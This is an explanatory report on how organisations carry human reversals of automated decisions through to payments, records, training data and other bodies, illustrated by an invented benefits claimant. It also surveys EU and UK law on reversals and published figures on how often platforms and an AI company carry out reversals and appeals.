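# Making human reversals of automated decisions take effect

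## What has to happen after a person overrules an automated decision?

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person or case without a human deciding the outcome. For example, a benefits agency's system stops a payment, an online platform's filter removes a post, or an employer's screening tool rejects an applicant. An override is a person's decision that replaces the system's output. If the automated decision has already taken effect, the override is also a reversal. Reversals take more work because money may already have moved and other systems may have acted on the result.

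*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), which deals with accountability for algorithmic systems, defines automated decisions more broadly, to include those that people make partly on information from software. It adds that an automated process may directly trigger another action, perhaps in another automated system, so a decision often has effects far from where the software made it. A component is any part of a system that stores, uses or acts on a decision, such as a payment engine, a list or a model. Propagation means carrying an override to every component and outside body that relied on the old decision.

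An organisation can only make a reversal take effect if it has the old decision's lineage, a record of which data produced the decision and where the decision then went. *Decision Provenance* (2018) proposed records of this kind, covering both the data flows that lead up to a decision and its effects across connected systems.

### An example: claimant C

One decision can have several consequences, as an invented case shows. Claimant C receives 400 a month from a benefits agency. The income feed used by the agency's software counts one month of her wages twice, so the agency's fraud model gives her a score of 0.83. This is above the threshold of 0.80, so the software treats her claim as fraudulent. Her payments stop for three months, and the agency raises a debt of 900 against her and collects 150 of it. A caseworker then reviews the case and finds in her favor.

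The caseworker records her finding in the case record. The old decision sits there and in five other places.

| Place | What it holds | What happens if nobody changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Case record | The fraud decision | Staff who open the file go on treating C as a fraud case |
| Payment engine | An instruction to stop the 400 a month | C still receives nothing |
| Debt ledger | A debt of 900, with 150 collected | Collection of the other 750 continues |
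| Stored inputs for scoring | One month's wages, entered twice | The next scoring run starts from the same wrong figures |
| Training data | C's case, labelled as fraud | A future model learns from a false example |
| Another agency's fraud list | C's name | The other agency treats her as a fraud risk |

C has missed out on 1,200 in payments and lost another 150 to the debt, so she is 1,350 short on the day the caseworker decides in her favor, not counting interest or other resulting costs. Correcting the case record alone returns none of that money.

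Working systems do sometimes use faulty input data. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a tool that showed workers risk scores for referrals. During deployment, some live database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers did not always see the correct score. The researchers found this by recalculating the inputs later and comparing them with the live values. Some of the differences were not errors, because the facts of a case change. For example, the adult first named in the file as the perpetrator may not be the one named later. Reviewers of old decisions face the same difficulty, since recalculating from today's data does not show which values the software used at the time. This is one reason to keep lineage.

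### The four tasks

The agency first has to carry out the override in every component. For C, this means restarting the payment, closing the debt, correcting the stored wages and the training label, and getting her name off the other agency's list. The caseworker's agency probably cannot edit that list itself, so it has to send a correction and check that the other agency has acted on it.

Restarting the payment does not make up for the three months C has already gone without it. The agency also has to undo the consequences of the wrong decision. Much of this work involves compensating actions, which are new actions that offset the effects of earlier ones that can't be erased. The back payment of 1,200 and the refund of the 150 are both compensating actions. If C borrowed money to pay her rent in the meantime, the back payment will not cover the interest.

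Even after that, the same decision may return. *Designing for Contestation* (2021), which looks to administrative law for lessons on review, asks whether an algorithmic review would simply produce the same result again. For C it would, because the same model applied to the same stored inputs gives 0.83, which is still above 0.80. The payment could stop again at the next scoring run, perhaps within weeks of the caseworker's finding. This is called recurrence, which means the same error happening again, to the same person or to someone else. Correcting the stored wages removes the immediate cause in C's case, but the agency also needs a precedence rule, which settles whether a human override or a newer system output wins when they conflict. If the newest entry always wins, an overnight batch run could cancel the caseworker's work, but if the human entry always wins, the override would stand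 even after a change in C's circumstances.

Finally, the agency must correct the error for everyone else it affected. The feed has probably counted other people's wages twice too, and most of them will not have complained. A look-back review searches past decisions for the same error. The agency must also repair the feed, and it can keep C's case as a regression test, which staff rerun after each change to check that the error has not returned.

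An organisation can complete any of these tasks and neglect the others. It might pay C everything it owes her but not repair the feed. Or it might repair the feed within a day, so that no new claimant suffers, but never look for the people whose payments it had already stopped.

The components differ across sectors, but the tasks are the same. When a platform restores a wrongly removed post, the post may disappear again because its fingerprint is still in a match bank, a store of digital fingerprints of known items that the platform uses to act automatically on every copy. When an employer overrules a rejection, someone else may already have the job, in which case the employer can only take a compensating action. An AI company may need to reverse an action that an AI agent took in somebody else's system.

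### Overruling a decision and halting a system

Overruling the fraud model's decision about C does not stop the model, and stopping the model would not reverse that decision or any other it had already made. People who campaign against a harmful system often want it stopped and its decisions reversed, but they may win only one of these.

Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, describe Australia's "robo-debt" scheme, in which the government matched welfare payments against tax returns over four years and raised debts automatically. Its letters pressed people to prove that they owed nothing, although the burden of proof lay with the government. When people appealed, a tribunal overturned debts on grounds that applied to the whole system, but the government kept using it. The government conceded that the scheme was unlawful and agreed to refunds only after a class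 action, and by then many people had paid without contesting their debts.

Organisations also often abandon an algorithm without reviewing its past decisions. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) found this in most of the cases it studied where an algorithm was abandoned after deployment. As far as the researchers could tell, employers did not rescreen applicants whom a discarded tool had rejected, and a child welfare agency did not reopen investigations it had closed. One of the few exceptions was in 2020, when UK exam boards withdrew every A-level grade that an algorithm had assigned and issued new grades based on teachers' assessments. This stopped the system and overruled its decisions at the same time. The boards had a substitute ready for each grade, which most organisations in this position do not.

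Two American disputes over home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, show that a single case can produce some of these outcomes without the others. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut people's hours of care. *The Fall of an Algorithm* reports that the state paid $460,000 in a settlement to three plaintiffs, while hundreds of others similarly affected received no compensation. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, add that the state granted back pay but resisted audits and, for a time, the withdrawal of the algorithm. In Idaho, a settlement guaranteed people their original care budgets and required the state to replace its budgeting system. The state agreed to this in 2017 but, according to Pi and colleagues, had still not finished in 2026.

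### How research on contestability treats reversal

Contestability is the ability to challenge a decision. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of the regulation of public sector AI, describes several ways to do so: control over the input data, requests to revise a decision, and audits. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to contest some wholly automated decisions, and much of the research starts from that right. This research mainly covers explanation and access to a review, and tends not to cover what happens after the reviewer reaches a new verdict, though some papers fit this description only partly.

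It almost exactly fits the account of contestability in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026). The paper defines contestability as information a person can use to demand the revocation of a past decision. It separates this from recourse, which is advice on what to change to get a better decision next time. "Revocation" covers a review, a correction, a reconsideration or a rerun. The information only has to be strong enough to trigger a review, not to overturn the decision. The account therefore ends at about the point where C's caseworker opens the file.

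In one of Huang and Grote's examples, which is close to C's case, a bank's system refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. A counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ for her to succeed, would expose the mistake only if it happened to mention the ratio. Huang and Grote think it simpler for the bank to show applicants their records, ask whether the records are right, and rerun the application after any correction. The same check would probably have caught C's duplicated month, but it would not have shown the agency where else the duplicated month had gone.

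*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) sets out when an agency should overturn a decision. Here x is C's true figures, x̃ is the figures on file, p̂ is the model's estimate of the probability of fraud, and τ is the threshold. The software decides against C when p̂(x̃) > τ, which here is 0.83 > 0.80. If C can prove x, and the model would have decided the other way on x, then the decision fails by the agency's own standard and the agency should overturn it. This argument assumes that the model is sound, but an agency could hardly reject that assumption without casting doubt on the model it relies on.

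The paper also accepts two other kinds of evidence: disagreement among equally well-supported models, and a relevant fact that the model never took into account, such as the drafts of an essay when a school accuses a student of cheating. Standard explanation methods do worse by its analysis, because at best they reveal an error in cases close to the person's own, and the decision about that person may still be right. The paper sets out precisely the grounds for reversal and the evidence people should be able to obtain, but it doesn't cover what the decision maker must do after conceding.

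Computer scientists have gone further on one of the four tasks. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) treats redress as a required part of any contestable system. A challenger may dispute a model's output, the reasoning that led to it, or the model as a whole, and the system must have a way to correct any fault the challenger establishes. In the paper's example, a lending rule counts career breaks against applicants, and redress means adding an exception for parental leave or training, which corrects the cause of the problem, potentially for everyone.

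C's complaint, however, concerns x. Leofante and colleagues set aside challenges to specific inputs as trivial in a footnote, because they do not require a change to M. That is correct for the model, but the agency still has substantial work to do, because the false x is still in storage and the output based on it has reached a ledger, a payment engine and another organisation.

People outside the research field seem to expect more than a new decision. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. The submissions describe a process that runs from a decision through notice, explanation and review to a new decision, which the person may also contest. Many also asked for compensation or for the decision's effects to be reversed. The submissions came mostly from universities and companies, so they are weak evidence of what claimants themselves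 want, though claimants probably want at least as much.

The clearest exceptions to the description both date from 2026. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* calls for a public register of appeals, their outcomes and the rule changes that followed, which would connect one person's successful appeal to how others are treated. Pi and colleagues studied 43 real disputes over AI systems and concluded that enforcing a win is a separate stage of the dispute, with its own monitoring and pressure, because institutions often delay or narrow the changes they agreed to. They also note that institutions often grant relief to individuals to avoid changing the system.

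This is the closest the research comes to C's problem, but by this stage they mostly mean the enforcement of court rulings, regulators' decisions and public promises of reform. They drew their cases from press coverage, academic studies and a database of AI incidents, which they acknowledge favour prominent disputes. A claimant whose name stays on another agency's fraud list after she has won would rarely appear in these sources.

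## What does the law require once a decision has been overruled?

Many laws on automated decisions let people ask for a review, but fewer specify what the organisation must do when the reviewer disagrees with the software. The fullest rule is Article 11(3) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, which protects people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers.

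### The Platform Work Directive

Article 11(3) applies where a decision infringes the rights of someone who works through a platform. The platform must then:

- rectify the decision without delay, and in any case within two weeks of adopting it;
- offer adequate compensation for the damage, if it cannot rectify the decision;
- in any event, take the steps necessary to avoid such decisions in future, which may mean changing the automated system or no longer using it.

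Article 11 covers decisions that software only supports, as well as those it takes by itself. This matters because Article 10(5) requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. If a manager closes a courier's account because of a fraud score, the courier can still rely on Article 11, even though the manager took the decision.

These duties apply only if the decision infringed the worker's rights, so winning a review does not always trigger them. Recital 49, in the preamble to the European Union directive, gives labour rights, non-discrimination and data protection as examples. If a platform suspended a courier because it had mixed up her delivery records with someone else's, it probably infringed her rights, since data protection law requires accurate data. If the reviewer lifts the suspension only because it was too harsh, there may be no infringement,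 and Article 11(3) would then require nothing more. A platform therefore has a reason to present its reversals as goodwill rather than admit an infringement.

Self-employed people cannot use Article 11 if they are "business users", a term from an earlier EU regulation for those who offer goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary.

### When is rectification due?

The directive gives a platform two weeks to reply to a worker's request for review, starting when it receives the request. The platform also has two weeks to rectify an infringing decision, but that period starts when it adopts the decision, so the deadline to rectify can pass before the reply is due.

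Suppose a platform suspends a courier on 1 March and gives her its reasons the same day. She asks for a review on 8 March. The platform has until 22 March to reply, but it should have rectified the suspension by 15 March. If she asks *r* days after the decision, the reply is due on day *r* + 14 and rectification on day 14. The rectification deadline comes first unless she asks on the day of the decision. If she waits until day 20 to ask, the rectification deadline has already passed.

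She may also learn of the decision late. For serious decisions, the platform must give written reasons by the date the decision takes effect, which can be later than the date the platform adopts it. If the platform adopts the suspension on 1 March and it takes effect on 11 March, she might have only four days before the rectification deadline.

Some harms have no clear starting date. Recital 49 extends the right to an explanation to "the lack of a decision". Wray's (2026) guide for trade unions, *The Platform Work Directive*, gives the example of an app that quietly stops offering a worker jobs. Wray thinks workers can contest this too, but it is hard to say when the platform adopted a decision it never announced and perhaps never consciously made.

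The two weeks for rectification seem to run from the original decision, because the article refers throughout to the decision that the worker is contesting. Wray also counts from the original decision. The deadlines would fit together if the two weeks started when the review ended, since the platform would then have two weeks to reply and another two to put things right.

The drafting history helps to explain the problem. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)762* (2024) reproduces the Commission's original proposal, which gave most platforms one week to reply and required them to rectify an infringing decision "without delay", but set no fixed limit. The final directive doubled the reply time to two weeks and added the two-week limit on rectification. Recital 49, which cannot override the article itself, still refers only to rectification "without undue delay". The legislators may not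 have checked the new limit against the time for replying.

Read literally, the article makes the platform responsible for its unlawful decisions whether or not anyone complains. This is demanding but not absurd, because the platform holds the records and a worker may not know that her rights are at stake. To comply, a platform would have to check serious decisions soon after making them and deal with most requests within days.

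Missing the deadline should not end the duty to rectify. Wray writes that when it is too late to rectify the problem, the platform must pay compensation and change or discontinue the system. The article is stricter because it allows compensation instead of rectification only where rectification is impossible, and a platform can still reopen an account on day 30. It also requires prevention "in any event", even where the platform rectified the decision on time.

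National governments could fix the timing themselves, since Article 26 lets them adopt rules more favourable to workers. For example, a state could keep the existing deadline and, for workers who complain later, add a second, short deadline that starts with the reply.

A request may also have to pass through an intermediary, such as a subcontractor. Workers engaged by an intermediary must have the same protection as those with a direct contract with the platform. Wray argues that the platform and the intermediary must therefore cooperate, so that the worker can send a request to the intermediary and get an answer from either of them. The directive does not extend the deadlines for these requests.

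### Does the courier get her lost earnings back?

If the platform reopens the courier's account after ten days, she can work again but has lost ten days' earnings. Article 11(3) mentions compensation only where rectification is not possible. The platform could argue that it has rectified the decision and owes her nothing. She could answer that reopening the account did not rectify the loss of those ten working days, and that she is owed compensation because they cannot be restored.

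Her argument seems the better one, and Article 18 gives it some support. It requires states to provide a right to redress, including adequate compensation, when a platform infringes rights arising from the directive. If the platform missed the deadline for rectification, she could claim under Article 18 for the loss the delay caused. It is less certain that she could use it for the first two weeks, particularly if the suspension infringed a right that comes from another law.

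### How far does the duty to prevent recurrence go?

The duty to avoid "such decisions" in future extends beyond the worker who complained. If the platform's software confuses the records of couriers with similar names, the platform would need to change how it matches records, not just correct one courier's file.

Article 10 contains a similar duty. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how individual decisions affect workers, and must involve workers' representatives. If the evaluation shows that decisions infringed someone's rights, the platform must take steps to avoid such decisions in future.

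Neither article requires a look-back review. But if the platform comes across another infringing decision, Article 11(3), read literally, would require it to rectify that one too, even without a complaint.

The platform also chooses the preventive steps itself. Workers' representatives receive information about the two-yearly evaluation, and workers and authorities can ask for it. But the directive does not require the platform to report each change it makes after a review. Courts and authorities can order the platform to disclose evidence once proceedings have begun. Breaches of Articles 7 to 11 can bring fines up to the higher limit in EU data protection law, which is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

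### Which countries had transposed the directive by the deadline?

A directive sets out what member states' laws must achieve, and each state must then transpose it (write it into national law). Only four of the 27 states met the deadline of 2 December 2026: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site 444, reported this count from the Brussels news site EUobserver.

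Human Rights Watch (2026) had counted three countries in late November, and Lithuania was not among them. The two counts are compatible if Lithuania finished in the last few days. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, also includes Italy and Slovakia in *All initiatives*, its list of national measures. The list dates Italy's decree to 9 September.

The other countries were at very different stages:

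- Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had put some parts of the directive into law, according to 444.
- Around ten states had closed consultations or published plans.
- Eight, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November, according to Human Rights Watch.
- France's labour minister had said in September that his country would miss the deadline, as Eurofound's *Platform Work Database* records.

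A Commission spokesperson said most states had not yet notified the Commission of their measures, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026).

A courier in Germany therefore generally cannot enforce Article 11(3) against a private platform yet. German courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot invent a two-week deadline. The Commission can take late states to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them. Human Rights Watch notes that in 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for transposing a whistleblower directive late. Such fines put pressure on governments but do not compensate workers.

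### Data protection law in the EU and the UK

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to far more organisations than the Platform Work Directive but requires less of them. It covers decisions that software makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Its minimum protection, summarised in Recital 48 of the directive, lets people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

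Article 22 of the GDPR does not specify what happens if a person successfully contests an automated decision. It sets no deadline for carrying out the new decision, does not mention the effects of the old one, and does not require the organisation to find out why the software was wrong. Another part of the GDPR gives an organisation one month, which it can extend, to tell a person what action it has taken on a request. An organisation could meet that deadline by writing that it has upheld the complaint, before it restarts any payment.

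Claimant C, whose benefits stopped because of a duplicated wage record, could be in an even weaker position. Public agencies often rely on a specific law that authorises the automated decision. In that case, Article 22 leaves the "suitable measures" to that law and does not itself list the three minimum rights. What C can demand after the caseworker's finding would then depend mostly on national benefits law.

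Even so, the GDPR does not let an organisation ignore its own reviewer. The right to contest a decision would have little point if a successful challenge changed nothing. An agency that keeps using a wage figure for C that it knows is wrong also breaches the GDPR's duty to keep personal data accurate, and people can claim compensation for damage caused by a breach. But C would have to rely on several provisions, whereas a courier could rely on one.

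The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. The new Article 22C requires organisations to give people information about a significant automated decision and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Like the EU article, it provides for a review but sets no requirements for what happens afterwards.

Guidance could fill some of this gap. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains the new rules on automated decision-making (ADM) in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance updated on 31 March 2026. The draft says that reviewers must be able to change the decision and should have the authority, training and data to do so. Organisations must act on a request within one month, or three if it is complex or the person has made several.

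The draft does not say whether "acting" includes applying a changed decision everywhere the original has gone, and it does not set out a duty to repair the harm. It mentions whether people can reverse or reduce a decision's effects, but only as something to consider when designing the process for representations. To help prevent further errors, it advises organisations to monitor review outcomes, because frequent changes may point to a system fault that organisations "may need to resolve". This advice is useful for a case like C's, though one successful challenge would not show a pattern.

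### The AI Act and the Digital Services Act

The EU's AI Act treats human overrides as a matter of product safety. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output, or stop the system. A tool that decides on welfare benefits would usually count as high-risk. The article sets no rules for what must happen to payments, debts or other records after an override.

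Under Article 20, a provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that it has reason to think does not comply with the Act, and must inform the organisations that use it. This is a strong duty to prevent recurrence, but a wrong decision about a person is not enough to trigger it. C's model might comply fully and still give her a false score, because the error came from the agency's income feed.

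The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, so organisations need to check which date now applies to their system.

The Digital Services Act goes further for individual users, although it covers fewer kinds of decisions. Under Article 20, online platforms other than small ones must let users complain about decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. If the complaint shows that the decision was unfounded, the platform must reverse it "without undue delay". The platform must not decide the complaint by automated means alone.

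The article expressly requires the platform to reverse its decision, but it does not say how long the reversal must last. If a match bank removes a restored video again, the second removal is arguably a new decision, so the user would have to complain again. The article does not require the platform to correct the match bank.

Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. It cannot impose a binding settlement, so a platform can lose and still leave the post down. Knowing how often platforms comply therefore requires evidence beyond the text of the law.

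### How the laws compare

The table covers only what each article requires. A person may have further rights under other provisions, such as a general right to compensation for a breach.

| Law | Deadline for carrying out the reversal | Undoing past harm | Preventing recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11(3) | Two weeks from the adoption of the original decision | Compensation where rectification is impossible | Yes, including changing or discontinuing the system if appropriate |
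| GDPR, Article 22 | None | Silent | Silent |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | None in the article; the ICO's draft says to act on requests within one month | Silent | Silent; the ICO's draft advises monitoring review outcomes |
| AI Act, Article 14 | None; the system must allow an override | Silent | Silent |
| AI Act, Article 20 | None; the provider must correct the system immediately | Silent | Yes, if the system does not comply with the Act |
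| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | "Without undue delay" | Silent, apart from reversing the decision | Silent |
| Digital Services Act, Article 21 | None; the body's decision is not binding | Silent | Silent |

Even the Platform Work Directive treats "the decision" as a single thing that a platform can rectify in one place. This may cause problems in practice, because the directive also lets workers transfer their ratings to another platform. If a worker has already transferred a wrong rating, Article 11(3) does not expressly require the first platform to tell the second about the correction. Duties to pass on corrections come from other rules, including Article 19 of the GDPR and, in the United States, credit-reporting law.

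## How often are reversals carried out?

The best available counts come from the independent dispute bodies under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act. These bodies hear complaints about removed posts, suspended accounts, and posts that a user reported but the platform left up. Their rulings are not binding, so a ruling overrides the platform's decision only if the platform adopts it. The counts therefore show how often platforms act on an outsider's ruling, and probably understate how often they carry out their own reviewers' decisions.

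### User Rights and its two measures

*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026) gives the 2025 results of User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. Two of the paper's five authors work for User Rights, and the other three work for Tremau, which sells moderation software and advice. Platforms pay for the dispute procedure, so User Rights has an interest in showing that it is worth the money.

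The first measure is the share of cases in which the platform ended up treating the content as User Rights recommended. This was 64.9% overall, but close to 90% at TikTok and only about 13% on Meta's platforms. The second measure is the share of cases in which the complainant got what they wanted. This was 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% at Meta.

The measures differ because a platform can follow a recommendation without changing anything. If User Rights agrees that a post should stay down and it stays down, that counts as a success only under the first measure. Both measures also count "immediate remedies" (35.8% of completed cases), where the platform gives way before User Rights has to rule. The table applies both measures to 100 invented cases.

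| Outcome | Cases | Handled as recommended | Complainant got what they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform gives way before a ruling | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Ruling against the platform, carried out | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Ruling against the platform, not carried out | 15 | No | No |
| Ruling in the platform's favour | 20 | Yes | No |
| Score | | 85% | 65% |

This platform scores 85% on one measure and 65% on the other, yet it carried out only half of the 30 rulings against it. Neither measure isolates the share of adverse rulings carried out, which matters most for reversals. TikTok's 90% may therefore include many early corrections, though these are still real reversals for the users concerned. If both measures cover the same cases, roughly half of Meta's 13% comes from cases where User Rights agreed with Meta and nothing had to change.

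User Rights can publish these figures because it has a standard process for asking platforms what they did after a ruling. CEAH, another dispute body, reported difficulties tracking what platforms do.

### Appeals Centre Europe

The largest set of rulings comes from Appeals Centre Europe, which made more than 10,200 decisions in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* of May 2026. Much less information is available about what happened after these rulings.

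| Decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Against the platform by default, because it sent no content | 7,378 | 72% |
| Against the platform after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| For the platform after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |

Appeals Centre Europe still receives no consistent data on whether platforms carry out its decisions, but its earlier *Transparency Report* (2025) gives some figures for the period to August 2025. Where Meta replied, it had implemented about half of the rulings against Facebook and Instagram, or around 100 cases. TikTok had replied in 20 cases and implemented half of them.

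These halves exclude cases in which the platform did not reply. The percentages in the same report imply roughly 1,000 rulings against Facebook and Instagram and about 170 against TikTok, so the centre knew that Meta had carried out about 10% of the rulings against it and TikTok about 6%. Those are minimums, because the centre issued more than half of all its decisions in August and platforms had little time to answer. TikTok's figure is still far below the 90% at User Rights, probably more because of early corrections and missing replies than because of any difference in TikTok's attitude to the two bodies.

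Cases brought by civil society groups are more telling, because the centre had seen the content. Three groups, digiQ in Slovakia, the "NEVER AGAIN" Association in Poland and Media Diversity Institute Global in Belgium, complained about hate speech that platforms had left up. The centre reviewed the content in more than 1,000 of their disputes and ruled against the platform in 68%, or at least 680. It knows of only "a handful" in which the platform then acted. In the others, platforms rejected the decision or did not respond.

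The posts were public, and the centre gives examples that stayed online, although a platform could have removed others without telling anyone. After a Champions League match in March 2026, the centre reviewed 20 racist comments on Instagram and found that Meta should have removed all of them. Several were still online when it wrote its report.

### What rates do platforms publish themselves?

Platforms must publish the share of these rulings that they implement. For the first half of 2025, Meta (2025) reports 32% for Facebook and 23% for Instagram, but does not explain what these are percentages of.

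For Facebook, Meta received 491 rulings, of which 196 upheld its decision and 295 reversed it. If Meta counted the upheld decisions as implemented, its rate would be at least 40%, so it seems to count only the reversals it carried out. It may have divided that number by all 491 rulings or by only the 295 reversals, which means it carried out between 32% and 53% of the reversals. The same calculation for Instagram, where 195 of 241 rulings were reversals, gives between 23% and 28%.

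These rates are higher than the 13% at User Rights, but they cover a different period and rulings from every dispute body. They also predate August 2025, when Appeals Centre Europe began issuing default decisions in large numbers.

### Why do platforms not carry out the rulings?

The law lets platforms decline rulings, but that alone does not explain the results. TikTok and Meta both received non-binding rulings from User Rights, yet the rates at which they carried them out differed by almost 80 percentage points. Meta seems to treat a ruling as a reason to review the case again, and its reviewer may disagree with the outside one. It reports a median of 42.5 hours between receiving a ruling and completing its "review and decision process".

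Eder and colleagues write that some platforms cannot easily trace a moderation decision from start to finish, which makes it hard to compile an account's history and send it to a dispute body. Meta gives users a reference number that often lets it find the case automatically. TikTok had no such number in 2025, so staff searched by hand, and Appeals Centre Europe took 118 days on average to decide a TikTok dispute, compared with 57 for Facebook.

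The problem is worst for suspended accounts. Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. Sometimes platforms said they could not find it, or sent something of little use, such as the text of the user's profile. The request may be part of the problem, because most of these accounts were suspended under rules about accounts, such as those against fake ones, and such a suspension need not be based on any single post. But Meta must have had some basis for each suspension, and it could send that instead.

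When a platform sends nothing for 30 days, the centre can rule for the user by default. A default ruling shows that the platform did not cooperate, but it doesn't show whether the original decision was wrong. User Rights has the same problem. It expected the platform to supply the restricted content in some of its cases about such content, and it decided 66% of those cases on the basis that information was missing, nearly always for the complainant.

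A platform has some reason to discount these default rulings. In the fewer than 150 suspension cases where Appeals Centre Europe did see the content, it agreed with the platform about 65% of the time. If the other cases are similar, restoring every account that won by default would bring back many that had broken the rules. But they may not be, since platforms might send content more readily when they expect to win. A platform that doubts a default ruling can review the account itself, and the user should not lose a good case because the platform withheld the evidence.

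Missing records and default rulings cannot explain the decisions that platforms did not carry out in the civil society cases, because Appeals Centre Europe had reviewed the posts. Platforms openly rejected some of these decisions, perhaps because they sincerely disagreed about what counts as hate speech under their own rules. The centre does not say how many decisions they rejected and how many they did not answer, so the extent of refusal is unknown.

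Platforms also dispute which cases the bodies may hear. YouTube maintains that comments fall outside the Digital Services Act. In October 2025 it also said that Appeals Centre Europe lacked the privacy safeguards to receive user data, according to the news story *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. The two have since made a data-sharing agreement and YouTube has begun sending content, so the privacy obstacle was at least partly practical.

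In May 2026 the BBC asked the companies about the centre's latest findings. MyJoyOnline's republished version of the story includes no reply from Meta. TikTok gave no on-the-record statement but said it deals with the centre through meetings and emails. YouTube said it enforces its hate speech policy rigorously and is committed to working with dispute bodies. The BBC also found that Meta frequently lifted bans when its journalists raised individual cases. Journalists tend to pick strong cases, but the lifted bans show that Meta could find and reverse at least some of these decisions when it chose to.

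### How often do platforms reverse their own decisions?

Very few users take their disputes to an outside body. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* (Maynard, 2026) adds up the reports that very large platforms filed for the second half of 2025. Users submitted 14,989 disputes to outside bodies, about one for every 3,000 complaints that the platforms decided themselves.

Platforms at least partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of those internal complaints (17.7 million of 45.3 million). TikTok reversed 46.2% and YouTube 9.6%. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints but disclosed no outcomes, so Maynard left it out of the rate. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports a lower rate over a longer period, 30% of the 165 million decisions appealed since the law began to apply.

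By Maynard's count, outside bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes they decided in the second half of 2025. The European Commission reports 52% for the first half of the year, for disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The default decisions that Appeals Centre Europe began issuing in August probably account for much of the rise, since platforms' judgement is unlikely to have worsened that much in six months.

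A high reversal rate could mean that a platform makes many mistakes or that it corrects them readily, and published accuracy rates are not enough to tell which. TikTok's software dealt with 93.8% of violating content without prior human review in the second half of 2025, and TikTok later confirmed 97.6% of those automated decisions as accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. On about 112 million removals, that implies around 2.5 million mistakes. Yet applying TikTok's reversal rate to its 15.4 million complaints gives about 7 million reversals. The difference may arise because complaints also cover other decisions, such as account bans, but the accuracy rate is still a poor guide to how many reversals a platform will have to carry out.

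Meta comes closer to measuring the result because it counts what it restored. In the first half of 2025, it received 3.8 million complaints about terminated Facebook accounts and restored 861,537 accounts, or about 23%. It also received 2.25 million complaints about removed posts and restored 786,034 posts, or about 35%. These percentages are approximate because some of the restorations followed complaints from earlier periods.

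The totals count each restoration once, on the day it happens, so it still counts as a success if a match bank triggers a second removal a week later. The totals also don't show whether Meta withdrew the strike, a penalty mark that can contribute to a later suspension. In a Romanian user's case, Appeals Centre Europe recommended that TikTok restore a video and remove the strike it had caused. TikTok said it had done both, but a count of restored videos would be the same if it had left the strike in place.

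### What do AI companies publish?

AI companies also ban accounts, and some publish figures. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the totals for the company's products, including the Claude assistant, for January to June 2026. The previous edition gave the same counts for the six months before that, and the campaign site No AI Lockout reproduces the appeal figures from it. The oldest figures below come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

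| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals that succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. The share of banned users who appealed hardly changed, at about 3.5%, but appeals became three times as likely to succeed. Anthropic may have banned more people wrongly, or its reviewers may have become more willing to lift bans. A single faulty rule that caught thousands of people would also produce this pattern.

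A breakdown by reason would help to tell these apart, but Anthropic does not give one there. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists grounds for a ban ranging from repeated usage policy violations to creating an account in an unsupported country. The totals also do not separate bans that software imposed automatically from those that a person decided. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that classifiers built on Claude models detect violations, but the report covers only some features of Claude.ai.

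The success rate also doesn't measure the error rate, because about 96% of banned users did not appeal. Many of them were probably running fake or abusive accounts, but some may have had a good case and given up. An appeal that succeeds in June may date from an earlier period. The figures do not show how long people waited, whether they regained everything they had lost, or whether the same classifier banned them again.

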